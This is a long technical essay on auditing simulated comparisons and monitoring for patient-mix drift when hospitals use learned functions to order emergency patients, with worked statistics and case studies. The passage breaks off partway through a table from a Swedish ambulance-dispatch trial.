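Passing this comparison before use doesn't guarantee that a learned function will keep performing well. In draft guidance on monitoring AI tools, the Royal College of Radiologists warns that their performance can change with software updates, patient demographics and imaging equipment.

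### Five premises

Suppose that a learned function stays within every limit in simulation and does at least as well as a simple rule. To conclude that a hospital can use it safely, one also has to accept five premises:

1. Limits on things a hospital can measure, such as waits, capture what safe behaviour means.
2. The simulator resembles the real service.
3. The acuity mixes in the tests cover those that will occur.
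4. If a different mix does occur, staff notice before much harm builds up.
5. Someone then acts.

The last two depend on how the hospital runs the function once it is in use. An auditor can examine the others beforehand.

### Can limits capture safe behaviour?

DeHollander and colleagues show how much the auditor's choice of limits matters. They compared nine hand-written rules in a simulated 30-bed department, measuring each patient's length of stay. They did not test a learned function, and they present their numbers to illustrate the method, not to recommend a rule.

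Three of the rules are the familiar benchmarks. A fourth, the additive score, adds a small amount for time in the department to a weight for acuity, so time mostly breaks ties. The remaining rules use two add-ons separately or combine them with the additive score. Workload balancing gives the highest-priority patient to a doctor who has far fewer patients than the others, and the partial fast track has one doctor take low-acuity patients first. All figures are in minutes.

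| Rule | Mean, all patients | Mean, low acuity | 99th percentile, low acuity | Mean, mid acuity | 99th percentile, mid acuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 195 | 170 | 325 | 263 | 483 |
| Fixed priority | 200 | 190 | 385 | 218 | 573 |
| Accumulating priority | 197 | 184 | 427 | 227 | 554 |
| Additive score | 195 | 188 | 393 | 203 | 497 |
| Workload balancing | 193 | 187 | 370 | 205 | 538 |
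| Partial fast track | 198 | 190 | 387 | 214 | 492 |
| Additive score with workload balancing | 195 | 192 | 404 | 196 | 599 |
| Additive score with fast track | 197 | 188 | 407 | 213 | 546 |
| Additive score with both | 195 | 192 | 374 | 189 | 534 |

The overall means differ by only 7 minutes, so a limit on the overall mean would hardly distinguish between the rules, even though the means for mid-acuity patients differ by 74 minutes. Accumulating priority has the second-best mean for low-acuity patients, at 184 minutes, but the worst 99th percentile, at 427 minutes. It would meet a limit of 185 minutes on the mean but fail a limit of 400 minutes on the 99th percentile. Only about 95 patients stayed longer than 427 minutes, so the 99th percentile is less certain than the mean.

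DeHollander and colleagues compare rules in three ways, first by means and tails. The second way uses a curve showing what share of a group has left the department by each point in time. A target such as "95 percent within six hours" corresponds to one point on this curve, and the curves for two rules can cross. Under first come, first served, it took 260 minutes for half of the mid-acuity patients to leave, the longest time among the nine rules, compared with 175 minutes under the additive score with both add-ons. But it took 395 minutes for 95 percent to leave, less than under accumulating priority (410) or fixed priority (420).

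The third measure is a utility score, which combines the results for low- and mid-acuity patients, weighted by how much stakeholders care about each. First come, first served ranked last when the score counted patients discharged within five hours, but second when the limit was seven hours. DeHollander and colleagues chose the weights themselves for demonstration, so these scores do not reflect the views of actual patients or staff.

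Limits can therefore express much of what safety means, but only if each category has several, including one on the longest waits. Some must also be absolute. In Furian and colleagues' busiest scenario, the forest would have met a limit requiring it only to do no worse than accumulating priority for category 5, even though 45 percent of those patients missed their target. Limits also cover only the harms that somebody thought of, so an auditor should read through the worst cases too.

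### What makes the comparison fair

The audit should test both policies on the same simulated patients. The computer should draw each patient's arrival time, category, consultation lengths and need for tests in advance, so that these stay the same whatever order the policy sets. Otherwise one policy may do better only because its simulated days were easier.

This also saves a lot of computing. If the average daily wait has a standard deviation of σ under both policies, and r is the correlation between their results, the variance of the difference is

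2σ² × (1 − r)

Suppose each policy's daily result has a standard deviation (σ) of 40 minutes. If each policy runs on its own random days, the variance of the difference between their results is 3,200. If both run on the same days and their results have a correlation (r) of 0.9, the variance falls to 320, so a tenth as many days give the same precision.

Furian and colleagues used the same evaluation days for the forest and the simple rules. DeHollander and colleagues probably did not, because their patient counts range from 12,008 to 12,671 depending on the rule. That difference of 663 is far more patients than a 30-bed department could still hold when a simulation ends. First come, first served may owe part of its advantage in the tails to dealing with 4 percent fewer patients than accumulating priority.

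The simple rule also needs as much tuning as the learned function. Furian and colleagues did this well, fitting the accumulating priority weights on the same 10,000 days that they used to train the forest. Lee and Lee never retuned their rule for higher loads, which made it easier for their network to beat. The tuned rule should also stay within the audit's limits, because beating a rule that leaves category 5 patients waiting too long is weak evidence for the learned function.

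The auditor should break down the results by triage category and number of consultations, and should set the limits before seeing any results. Among DeHollander and colleagues' nine rules, workload balancing has the lowest overall mean; first come, first served has the lowest mean for low-acuity patients; the additive score with both add-ons has the lowest mean for mid-acuity patients; and fixed priority has the shortest maximum stay. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could justify any of these four rules.

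### Does the simulator resemble the service?

The ultrasound study, *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab*, is a useful test of this premise because it compared every policy under the same arrivals, no-shows, scan lengths and staff absences on each of 365 simulated days. Its simulated laboratory has seven rooms, six sonographers and 38 appointments a day. Some appointments are for fetal scans, which only one room and four of the sonographers can handle.

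The learned policy only matched the average waits of the best simple rule, which takes on-time patients first, then late ones, then early ones. The two policies made identical choices in the same situations on more than 80 percent of the days. The learned policy did worse at finishing on time and incurred larger penalties after the 5 p.m. closing. The team trained it only once, so another training run might have produced a better or worse policy.

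The simulator is the weaker part. The team estimated arrival times, no-shows and scan lengths from one week of handwritten records covering 184 patients, many of them incomplete, and had to guess how often sonographers take breaks. They did not check whether the simulated waits matched the real ones, because they had only five days of data, and day-to-day variation was about as large as the differences between policies. Furian and colleagues could not make this check because the department they simulated has no real counterpart.

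A hospital with a year of records can build the simulator from the first nine months, run it on the arrivals of the last three, and compare the simulated waits in each category with the recorded ones. For this comparison, the simulator has to select patients as the staff do, because using fixed priority would make the simulated waits wrong even if everything else in the simulator were right.

Simulator errors that affect both policies similarly matter less in a comparison. If consultations are 5 percent longer than in the simulation, the simulated waits will be too short under both policies, but the better policy will probably still be the better one. Other errors favour one policy. If long waits make patients sicker and their consultations longer, a simulator that ignores this will make whichever policy creates more long waits look better than it is. The learned function can also benefit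 more from the simulator's peculiarities, because it was trained in the simulator and has many more parameters than a simple rule.

It therefore helps to vary the doubtful assumptions. Furian and colleagues made consultation lengths more and less variable while keeping their averages the same. The forest scored about 10 percent better than accumulating priority in both cases, compared with 8.5 percent originally. This is reassuring about the assumed variability of consultation lengths, although they retrained the forest and retuned the weights each time.

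### The missing test with a frozen function

That retraining is also why their results for other acuity mixes cannot support the third premise: they never tested a frozen forest.

The ultrasound study did test its learned policy under changed conditions without retraining it. It raised the no-show rate from 10 to as much as 40 percent, changed the scan lengths and made arrival times more or less erratic. Waits under the learned policy rose and fell much as they did under the simple rule. More no-shows make the day easier, so that change was a mild test, but longer scans make it harder. The laboratory has no triage categories, so the study did not test a shift in the mix of patient urgency.

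An experiment on acuity could use Furian and colleagues' department. The experimenter would train the forest and tune the accumulating priority weights on the original mix, then run both unchanged on every other mix. A retrained forest and retuned weights would run on the same days. Published scores on the combined objective fill part of the table, and a question mark means nobody has measured the result.

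| Conditions in the test | Forest, frozen | Forest, retrained | Accumulating priority, frozen | Accumulating priority, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 272.8 | 272.8 | 298.3 | 298.3 |
| Categories 3, 4 and 5 about equal | ? | 342.8 | ? | 369.0 |
| Mostly category 3 | ? | 659.3 | ? | 704.7 |
| Mostly category 5 | ? | 193.7 | ? | 180.4 |
| Category 2 doubled | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Original mix, but category 4 patients sicker | ? | ? | ? | ? |

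Each cell should also list any limits that the policy broke, because a good total can hide starvation.

The gap between the first two columns is the performance lost by not retraining. If the frozen forest scores worse than the frozen weights on a new mix, the simple rule is safer to leave in place. The last column matters to a hospital that can retune eight weights overnight but would need weeks to retrain and recheck a forest. If the frozen forest scored 750 on the mostly category 3 mix, for example, the hospital would do better to switch to retuned weights, which score 704.7.

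The last two rows cover kinds of shift that Furian and colleagues did not try. The experiment should also separate the effect of the mix from the effect of the workload. Swapping categories 3 and 4 adds about 5 percent to the doctors' work, so a second run with 5 percent fewer arrivals would keep the workload constant. Training several forests from different random starting points would show whether the results depend on luck.

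An auditor could use a wider search to map where the frozen forest starts to break the limits. If the shares of categories 2 to 5 vary in steps of 5 percentage points, there are 1,771 possible mixes, and 1,000 days of each come to about 1.8 million simulated days. That is less than a thousandth of the 2.5 billion runs in the first stage of the annealing search alone, which ran each of the 10,000 training days 250,000 times.

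The next change in the mix of patient urgency may fall outside the range tested. The tests should cover at least the largest changes in the hospital's records from recent years, including spring 2020, and go some way beyond them. The audit report should state the range tested, because the comparison offers no assurance outside it.

### Why replaying hospital records is weaker than it looks

An auditor could test the function on real records instead of in a simulator. For each time a doctor became free, the auditor gives the function the list of patients who were waiting and compares its choice with the staff's.

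This works well for a program that reads X-rays, since its answer does not change the image, but selecting a patient changes the queue. Suppose that at 2 p.m. staff took patient A, who needed 30 minutes, while the function would have taken B, who needed 10. Under the function, the doctor would have been free again at 2:10, with A still waiting, and could have seen C then. In the records, the doctor is next free at 2:30, with A gone and B still waiting, so the next comparison takes place in a queue that the function would not have produced. This is an example of interference, where the treatment of one patient affects what happens to the others.

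The queue under the function soon differs from the queue under the staff. If the two agree on 70 percent of choices, as the forest and the hindsight schedules did, and each choice is independent, the chance that they agree ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or under 3 percent. Four busy doctors make ten choices in less than an hour. Some differences disappear when the queue empties, but on a crowded day it may not empty for many hours.

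The ultrasound team also compared choices this way, in situations that the simple rule had produced. They state that the comparison shows where the two policies differ but does not measure how well the learned one performs.

Off-policy evaluation is a family of methods that try to estimate how a new policy would perform from records made under an old one. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends it, along with running the system silently, before a clinical trial. The basic method gives each recorded day a weight:

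weight = product over all choices of f / g

Here g is the probability that staff would make the recorded choice in that situation, and f is the probability that the new function would make it. Days count for more when the function would be likely to make the same choices as staff. But a function such as the forest always makes the same choice in the same situation, so f is either 1 or 0, and a single disagreement gives the whole day a weight of zero. With 100 choices a day and 70 percent agreement, only about three days in ten quadrillion would have a weight above zero.

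More refined methods use shorter periods or fill in the missing outcomes with a model. Shorter periods miss slow harms such as starvation, and a model that predicts the rest of the day is itself a simulator. All these methods assume that the records include whatever influenced the staff. If a nurse called a patient in early because he looked grey, and nobody recorded that, the estimate will be biased.

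A better approach is to use the patients in the records but not the order in which they were seen. The auditor feeds the real arrivals, categories and consultation lengths into the simulator, and each policy selects the next patient. This preserves the real acuity mix and its daily variation. The auditor must still assume how long consultations would have taken for people who left without being seen.

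### Running the function in the background

In shadow running, or a silent trial, the function receives live data but staff do not see its choices. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS example. The team reviewed the output afterwards and used the findings to configure the software and prepare the safety documents. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that shadow data reflect the case mix the system will meet in use, which older training data may not.

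A silent trial tests a selection function well in every respect except its effect on waits. It shows whether the inputs arrive on time, how often they fall outside the training range, and which patients the function keeps passing over. It would also show whether the function needs information that a working department could collect only with extra data entry or cameras, as DeHollander and colleagues warn some learned policies do.

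A trial that records the function's choices while staff still run the queue will not reveal starvation, in which a patient is passed over repeatedly, because staff call in the patients the function would leave waiting. If the function passes over a category 5 patient 20 times, a nurse may still call that patient in after two hours, so the six-hour wait that the function would have caused never happens. Hospitals also have little formal guidance on how to run or report such trials, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review.

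Interference can also bias a randomised trial. Suppose two patients arrive together, each needs 10 minutes, and a coin toss decides who goes first. Each waits 5 minutes on average. If a trial gives one of them priority, that patient waits 0 minutes and the other waits 10, so the measured benefit is 10 minutes even though the average wait is still 5. Assigning whole days or departments to each policy avoids most of this problem.

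### Checking every possible state of a forest

Simulations and trials test only the situations that arise in them. A mathematical proof could cover every situation, so its conclusion would hold under any mix of patient urgency. Such a proof is possible in principle for a forest of decision trees, because the trees' thresholds divide all possible states into a finite number of boxes, and the forest's output is constant within each box.

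With 50 inputs and 20 thresholds for each, there would be 21⁵⁰ boxes, a number with 67 digits and far too many to check one by one. But an auditor can often prove a property without checking them all. One such property is "if a category 5 patient has waited more than five hours, the forest chooses category 5". For each tree, the auditor looks only at the end points that such a state can reach, and notes the lowest probability they give to category 5 and the highest they give to category 4. If three trees have minimums of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 for category 5, and maximums of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for category 4, the sums are 1.4 and 1.2, so category 5 beats category 4 in every such state. The auditor then repeats the comparison for the other six queues.

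If the sums overlap, the property may still hold, because the worst cases of different trees may not be able to occur together. The auditor can split the states into smaller groups and try again, or use a constraint solver, a program that searches for a state that breaks the property. The work can grow exponentially with the number of trees, so a check of 200 trees is not guaranteed to finish. The search must also exclude impossible states, such as one in which the median wait in a queue exceeds the longest. Furian and colleagues did not attempt this kind of check, which would require access to the trees.

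Trees make long waits easier to check because the forest's output stops changing once a wait passes the highest threshold. A proof that covers a wait just above that threshold therefore also covers a wait of three days. Failures are easier to find for the same reason. If the solver finds a state in which the forest passes over a category 5 patient whose wait is already beyond the threshold, further waiting alone will never change that choice.

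The wording of the property matters as much as the proof. An auditor might prove only that the forest chooses a category 5 patient who has waited five hours when nobody in category 2 or 3 is waiting. The forest could satisfy this property and still leave the category 5 patient waiting all day if the category 3 queue never emptied, even though the condition sounds like a reasonable concession to urgent patients.

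## Detecting a shift while the function is in use

If the mix of patient urgency moves outside the tested range, somebody has to notice before much harm builds up. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of the AI health-care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

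### Inputs, choices and outcomes

A hospital can monitor what goes into a selection function, what the function chooses, and what happens to patients. The inputs are the quickest to collect. A department with 100 patients a day records 100 triage categories a day, and the function's choices don't directly affect those categories. The length of each queue and its longest current wait are also available immediately, but they depend partly on the function. A hospital cannot tell from the acuity mix alone whether any patients are worse off.

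The function's choices show whether a shift has changed its behaviour. Each time a doctor becomes free, the computer can work out which patient the benchmark rule would have taken from the same queue and record whether the function chose someone else. The hospital bought the function because it departs from the rule, so a departure is not an error in itself. But a sudden change in the rate of departures is worth investigating, and so is a run of departures in which the same patient is passed over. If accumulating priority would have called the same category 5 patient 15 times in a row and the function took someone else each time, the hospital can see starvation starting while the patient is still in the waiting room.

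A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a similar idea in radiology. A monitor compares the output of a program that detects brain bleeds with that of five independent models and treats low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. The monitor needs no access to the program's internals, so a hospital could use the same approach with a function that the vendor keeps secret. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement adds that hospitals should track whether clinicians use a tool as intended. If nurses override the function whenever it passes over someone who looks ill, good waiting times may be due to the nurses rather than the function.

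Outcomes are the most informative sign of a shift, but they take the longest to observe. The hospital knows how long a patient waited within hours and usually knows within a day whether the patient was admitted. Deterioration may take days to appear, and deaths may take weeks.

### Comparing two periods

The population stability index reduces the difference between two mixes to one number. If bⱼ is category j's share of patients in a reference period and aⱼ is its share now, then

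index = Σ (aⱼ − bⱼ) × ln(aⱼ / bⱼ)

A category adds nothing if its share is unchanged. Otherwise it adds a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign. Suppose that categories 4 and 5 swap shares in Furian and colleagues' department:

| Category | Share before | Share after | Difference | ln(after / before) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
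| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 51.5% | 22% | −0.295 | −0.851 | 0.251 |
| 5 | 22% | 51.5% | 0.295 | 0.851 | 0.251 |

The index is 0.50, which is a large change by a common convention that treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as large changes. If category 5 rises only from 22 to 27 percent, and category 4 falls to match, the index is 0.015, which counts as stable regardless of how many patients the hospital has.

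The convention also does not account for chance variation. When nothing has changed, an index for four categories averages about 3 divided by the number of recent patients, or about 0.1 for a hospital that computes it each day for 30 patients. On 13 percent of such days no category 2 patient arrives, and the index is infinite unless the software adds a small constant. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* treats the index as a lightweight signal that can trigger a deeper review, and using it for more than that is hard to justify.

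A two-sample test takes chance into account. It measures the difference between a reference sample and a recent one, then works out how often a difference that large would arise if both came from the same population. For triage categories, the chi-squared test does this. With samples of equal size, it squares the difference between the two counts in each category, divides by their total, and adds up the results. Take 1,000 patients from each period, with category 4 falling from 515 to 465 and category 5 rising from 220 to 270. The sum is

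50² / 980 + 50² / 490 = 7.65

Without a real change, the sum would exceed 7.81 in 5 percent of comparisons, which is the usual threshold for detecting a shift. Even with 1,000 patients in each sample, the sum for this shift falls just short of that threshold. For the full swap, 100 patients in each sample are plenty.

For a single measurement, such as age, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative curves. Maximum mean discrepancy compares many inputs at once. To calculate it, the analyst scores how similar each pair of patients is, adds the average scores within each sample and subtracts twice the average score between the samples. The result is near zero if the samples are alike. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the analyst can pool the patients, split them at random into two groups many times and count how often the result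 is at least as large.

All the tests that Dolin and colleagues list assume independent observations. Successive states of a queue are not independent, because the same patient may appear in 20 of them, so testing arrivals is safer. Repeated testing also produces false alarms, and a hospital that tests every day at the 5 percent level can expect about 18 a year.

### A running score for each arrival

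The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids choosing a period to test, because it updates a score with every patient. It needs the usual mix, p, and an alternative mix to look for, q. The score S starts at zero. When a patient in category j arrives, it becomes

new S = max(0, old S + ln(qⱼ / pⱼ))

Patients whose urgency level is more common under the alternative mix increase the score S, and other patients decrease it, but never below zero. The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

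For the swap of categories 4 and 5, each category 5 patient adds 0.851, each category 4 patient subtracts 0.851, and categories 2 and 3 leave the score unchanged. If the first five patients are in categories 5, 5, 4, 5 and 3, the scores after each patient are 0.85, 1.70, 0.85, 1.70 and 1.70. With h = ln(10,000) = 9.21, an alarm requires 11 more category 5 patients than category 4 patients since the score was last at zero.

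On the usual mix, the score tends to fall and stays near zero. After the swap, it rises by an average of

0.515 × 0.851 − 0.22 × 0.851 = 0.251

per patient, so the alarm comes after about 9.21 / 0.251, or 37 patients. In a department with 100 patients a day, that takes nine hours. For the rise from 22 to 27 percent, a chart designed for that alternative gains only 0.0078 per patient and needs about 1,200 patients, or 12 days.

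The threshold of ln(10,000) limits false alarms. If the mix has not changed, each time the score leaves zero it has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the threshold before returning to zero, so false alarms are at least 10,000 patients apart on average. The actual average is about 68,000 patients for the chart designed for the swap and more than a million for the other, more cautious chart. An auditor could simulate the more cautious chart on the usual mix and lower its threshold until false alarms came about every 10,000 patients. That would cut its detection delay from about 1,200 patients to roughly 450.

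These figures assume that the hospital knows its usual mix exactly, that the mix is the same at all hours, and that each patient's category is independent of the previous patient's. Departments may see more minor complaints in the evening, so the chart needs a separate usual mix for each part of the day and week. The same method also works for monitoring choices. If departures from the benchmark rule rise from 20 to 30 percent, a chart designed for that change alarms after about 330 choices. But successive choices are made from much the same queue, so false alarms may come more often than the formula predicts.

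The figures also assume that the hospital knows the new mix in advance. The table gives the average number of patients before an alarm when the hospital guesses the new mix correctly and when it guesses wrong, with h = ln(10,000) throughout.

| Chart designed for category 5 at | Category 5 rises to 51.5% | Category 5 rises to 27% |
|---|---|---|
| 51.5% | 37 | 4,800 |
| 27% | 110 | 1,200 |

Designing the chart for the smallest shift that matters is better, because the chart still works nearly as well when the shift turns out to be large. Neither chart can detect a doubling of category 2 with an offsetting fall in category 3, because neither category affects the score. A hospital therefore needs several charts, each designed to detect a different shift.

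### Why an alarm about inputs is not an alarm about harm

The size of a shift in the mix poorly predicts its effect on waits. The next table shows three changes to the mix of Furian and colleagues' patients. The last column gives each change's effect on the long-run average wait for a single doctor who is busy 90 percent of the time and sees patients in order of arrival.

| Change | Stability index | Doctors' total work | Average wait |
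|---|---|---|---|
| Categories 4 and 5 swap shares | 0.50 | down 7% | falls by more than a third |
| Categories 3 and 4 swap shares | 0.60 | up 6% | roughly doubles |
| 10 percent more patients, same mix | 0 | up 10% | grows more than tenfold |

The two swaps have similar indexes but opposite effects. The third change, in the number of arrivals, is the most dangerous, but the index does not detect it, so a hospital also has to chart arrivals. This change led the accumulating priority rule to leave category 5 patients waiting nearly six hours on average, even with the mix unchanged.

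A real shift can have only a slight effect on a queue. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services in Israel uses to decide which chronic patients its nurses follow up first. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new kit for one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase, and by mid-year its monitoring had detected drift in the results. The team then ran the model with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the drift would have changed the predicted risk of hospitalisation by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10 percent of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1 percent. The alarm was correct and worth investigating, but most patients' places in the order would hardly have changed. Noori and colleagues add that drift in a more important input could have done more damage.

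Dolin and colleagues therefore use two separate tests. The first checks whether the data have changed, and if they have, the second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a margin τ, which the hospital sets according to what matters clinically. For a queue, waiting until the first test finds a change would be unwise, since a hospital can continuously check waiting times against their limits, whether or not the mix of urgency has changed.

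### The same mix with sicker patients

Patients within a triage category can become sicker while the category's share of patients stays the same, so a stable mix does not rule out a shift in urgency. An index or chart based on triage categories would not show such a shift.

Admissions give a fairly quick warning. In the earlier relabelling example, the chance of admission for patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 2 to more than 4 percent. A CUSUM chart designed for a rise from 2 to 4 percent, with the same threshold, would need about 1,200 low-acuity patients to detect the change. Such a rise may occur because arriving patients are sicker, or because the function makes low-acuity patients wait longer and some get worse in the waiting room. Vital signs from triage help to separate these causes because nurses take them before the function has chosen anyone.

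Nurses may also have started to grade the same patients differently. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses a comparable problem, in which a clinical AI system and the automated judge that grades its outputs can both change. The paper suggests having the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of reference cases, along with clinician review of new cases. A department could give its triage nurses the same 50 written cases every few months. If their grades hold steady while low-acuity admissions rise, a change in grading is less likely to explain the rise.

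### Alarms that allow for the new mix

Sequential methods from machine learning are designed to ignore a harmless change in the mix and respond only when a model's predictions go wrong. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this with weighted conformal martingales, which amount to a series of bets.

Suppose a model predicts each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Once the outcome is known, the monitor measures the error and computes p, the share of patients so far whose errors were at least as large. If nothing has changed, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and, after each patient, multiplies it by

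1 + ε × (p − 0.5)

where it sets ε to −1, 0 or 1 before seeing p. With ε at −1, it is betting that errors have grown. A patient with a p of 0.05 then multiplies the stake by 1.45, and one with a p of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The actual method spreads its stake over the three bets. Without a real change, the bets break even on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An alarm at 100 thus carries at most a 1 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system, whereas a CUSUM chart will give one eventually.

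The weights adjust for changes in the patient mix. If more young adults start to arrive, the monitor compares each new error mainly with earlier errors for young adults. An alarm then means either that the predictions have become worse in a way the new mix does not explain, or that the new patients are too unlike earlier ones for weighting to work. A second monitor that tracks only the inputs helps to distinguish these two causes.

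In a test on medical expenditure data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a mild shift after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The unweighted version raised needless alarms and the weighted version did not. When they changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, the weighted version took an average of 116 cases to raise an alarm, against 537 for a method that directly tracks failures of the model's prediction ranges. The unweighted version took 115, so the benefit of weighting is fewer needless alarms. The tests used stored datasets, and two of the three in the speed comparison were about bicycle hire and superconductors.

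The method suits a risk model better than a queue. After publication, Prinster and colleagues corrected their theory by adding the assumption that the order of past observations does not affect the next one. Their experiments satisfy this assumption, but waiting times do not, because the next patient's wait depends on how long the last few patients have been waiting. The method also needs each patient's true outcome.

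### Shift detection in hospital data

Some detectors work without data on outcomes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a model on data from 2010 to 2018 to predict death in hospital within two weeks, then simulated its use in 2019 and 2020. Their detector uses maximum mean discrepancy to compare the model's predictions for recent patients with those for a reference group. They chose this pairing of predictions and maximum mean discrepancy after trying several other combinations on artificial shifts. The detector ran on a 14-day rolling window, and tests with 1,000 hospital stays worked best for deciding when to update the model.

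The detector found no shift between the pandemic period as a whole and earlier years. With a rolling window, it did find one in April 2020, during the first wave. A hospital that tested only once, on several months of pooled data, would have missed it. The published counts also imply that the share of patients without a recorded triage level was more than three times as high in the pandemic sample as in the earlier one. That alone would be a serious change for a selection function, so a monitor should also count patients with no recorded level.

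Two hospitals' switch to a more sensitive troponin test, used to diagnose heart attacks, caused no detectable shift, but changes in how often another hospital ordered two other blood tests did cause shifts, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Whether a shift counts as harmful can also depend on the measure of accuracy. When a model moved from community to academic hospitals, its AUC for younger patients rose by 0.07, but another measure, which focuses on finding the patients who die, fell by 0.26.

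A shift may also be temporary. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) applied Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to a model in use during the pandemic. Two blood measurements, lactate and albumin, differed significantly from the training data in 2021 but not in 2023.

Noori and colleagues examined a larger system in New York, where a model predicts which patients will miss their appointments. Over eight months it produced 2.9 million predictions for 791,319 patients. Its AUC was 0.646 overall but fell by as much as 0.084 during severe weather, which its inputs do not describe. It also underestimated absences from evening appointments, predicting a rate of 32 percent when the actual rate was 59 percent. Evening appointments made up 0.07 percent of the records, so this error had almost no effect on the overall figures. An error confined to category 2 at night could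 stay hidden in the same way.

### Late outcomes, and outcomes that the function changes

Deaths are too rare and too slow to serve as a first warning. Suppose 1 in 1,000 emergency patients dies within a week and a faulty function doubles the rate. A CUSUM chart designed for that change, again with a threshold of ln(10,000), would need about 24,000 patients to detect it. About 48 of them would have died, twice the usual number. Collecting and reporting outcomes adds further delay, which Subasri and colleagues allowed for by using the previous 60 days of data when they updated their model.

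Data on waiting times are available much sooner, and a hospital can use them before a wait ends, because a breach is certain once a patient has waited longer than the maximum for their category. Counting breaches among patients who are still waiting also avoids the bias that comes from leaving out unfinished waits.

Using the function changes some outcomes. If a risk model moves a patient to the front of the queue and prompt treatment prevents a collapse, the records show a high predicted risk and no collapse. The better the service responds to the predictions, the less accurate they appear, so a fall in AUC can be a sign that prompt treatment is working.

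The function can also affect its own inputs. Noori and colleagues studied a model that warns of organ failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. After a warning of circulatory failure, 74 percent of patients had a lactate test within four hours, compared with 60 percent at other times. Doctors may have ordered the extra tests because of the warnings or because they had noticed the same decline themselves. Either way, the model then received fresher data about the patients it had flagged.

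The opposite case is more worrying. Among patients who went into circulatory failure within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last lactate result was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. Tests before use had suggested that such an effect would be minor. A selection function with the same weakness would treat patients nobody had checked for hours as if they were getting better, and would leave them waiting still longer. A monitor should therefore record the age of each measurement as well as its value. If the hospital also used the benchmark rule on a few randomly chosen days each month, it would have outcomes that the function had influenced less.

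### Small hospitals and too many alarms

A chart needs a certain number of patients, not a certain number of days, so small hospitals wait longer for every alarm. With a threshold of ln(10,000) and Furian and colleagues' usual mix, the delays are roughly as follows:

| Change | 100 patients a day | 20 patients a day |
|---|---|---|
| Categories 4 and 5 swap shares | 9 hours | 2 days |
| Category 5 rises from 22% to 27% | 12 days | 2 months |
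| Low-acuity admissions rise from 2% to 4% | 16 days | 11 weeks |
| Deaths rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 8 months | more than 3 years |

Pooling data across hospitals helps detect a shift that affects all of them, but it works badly for a local shift. If categories 4 and 5 swap at one of five equally large hospitals, category 5's share of the pooled patients rises only from 22 to 28 percent. A chart designed for that rise needs about 850 patients, or 170 from each hospital, whereas the affected hospital's own chart would need 37. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a separate monitor for each clinical centre, and hospitals could run these alongside a pooled one.

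Small numbers also cause false alarms. In Bern, Noori and colleagues charted the gap between the model's AUC for men and for women over successive 18-day periods. The score briefly rose to 0.231, above its threshold of 0.225. They attribute the alarm to small groups of patients, which is plausible because the pilot included only 64 women and they had estimated normal variation from two periods.

Staff who get too many false alarms stop responding to them. A department that runs 50 charts, each with a threshold of ln(10,000), could have a false alarm every 200 patients, or every other day. Raising each threshold to ln(500,000) limits the total to at most one per 10,000 patients on average. The delay in detecting a shift grows only in proportion to the threshold, from 37 to 52 patients for the full swap and from about 1,200 to 1,700 for the small shift.

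Some correct alarms are not worth sending. In Bern, 16.5 percent of the model's own warnings came within an hour of admission, when doctors were already at the bedside. These warnings were about as common for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated, and the team stopped sending them. A department could likewise send alarms about the acuity mix to an analyst for the next working day and interrupt the staff on duty only when a patient is close to a wait limit.

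## What happened in services that ordered patients by learned scores

Two Swedish ambulance dispatch centres and the UK's liver transplant service have used learned scores to help decide which patient to serve next, and have published results. Swedish dispatchers received the score as advice and were free to ignore it. The UK score ranks a national waiting list, and doctors who disagreed with a patient's rank could not override it.

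### A randomised trial in ambulance dispatch

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested whether a risk score helps dispatchers send the next free ambulance to the sickest person waiting. The MADLAD trial ran in Uppsala from February 2021 to December 2024 and added a second region, Västmanland, in June 2024. The two regions have about half a million people and 32 ambulances at peak hours. Dispatchers there usually keep an ambulance in reserve for the most urgent calls, so shortages mostly affect patients a nurse has given a lower priority. The trial included only adults from this lower-priority group.

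When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected which waiting patients to compare, and the computer randomly assigned the decision to one of two arms. In one arm, the screen marked the patient with the highest risk score and showed in red or orange whether the model's confidence was high or low. In the other, the computer calculated the scores but hid them. In both arms, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls before deciding which patient would get the ambulance.

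The primary outcome was whether the ambulance went to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which combines vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and temperature. The ambulance crew measured these signs on arrival. A tie counted as a correct choice.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 585 | 660 |
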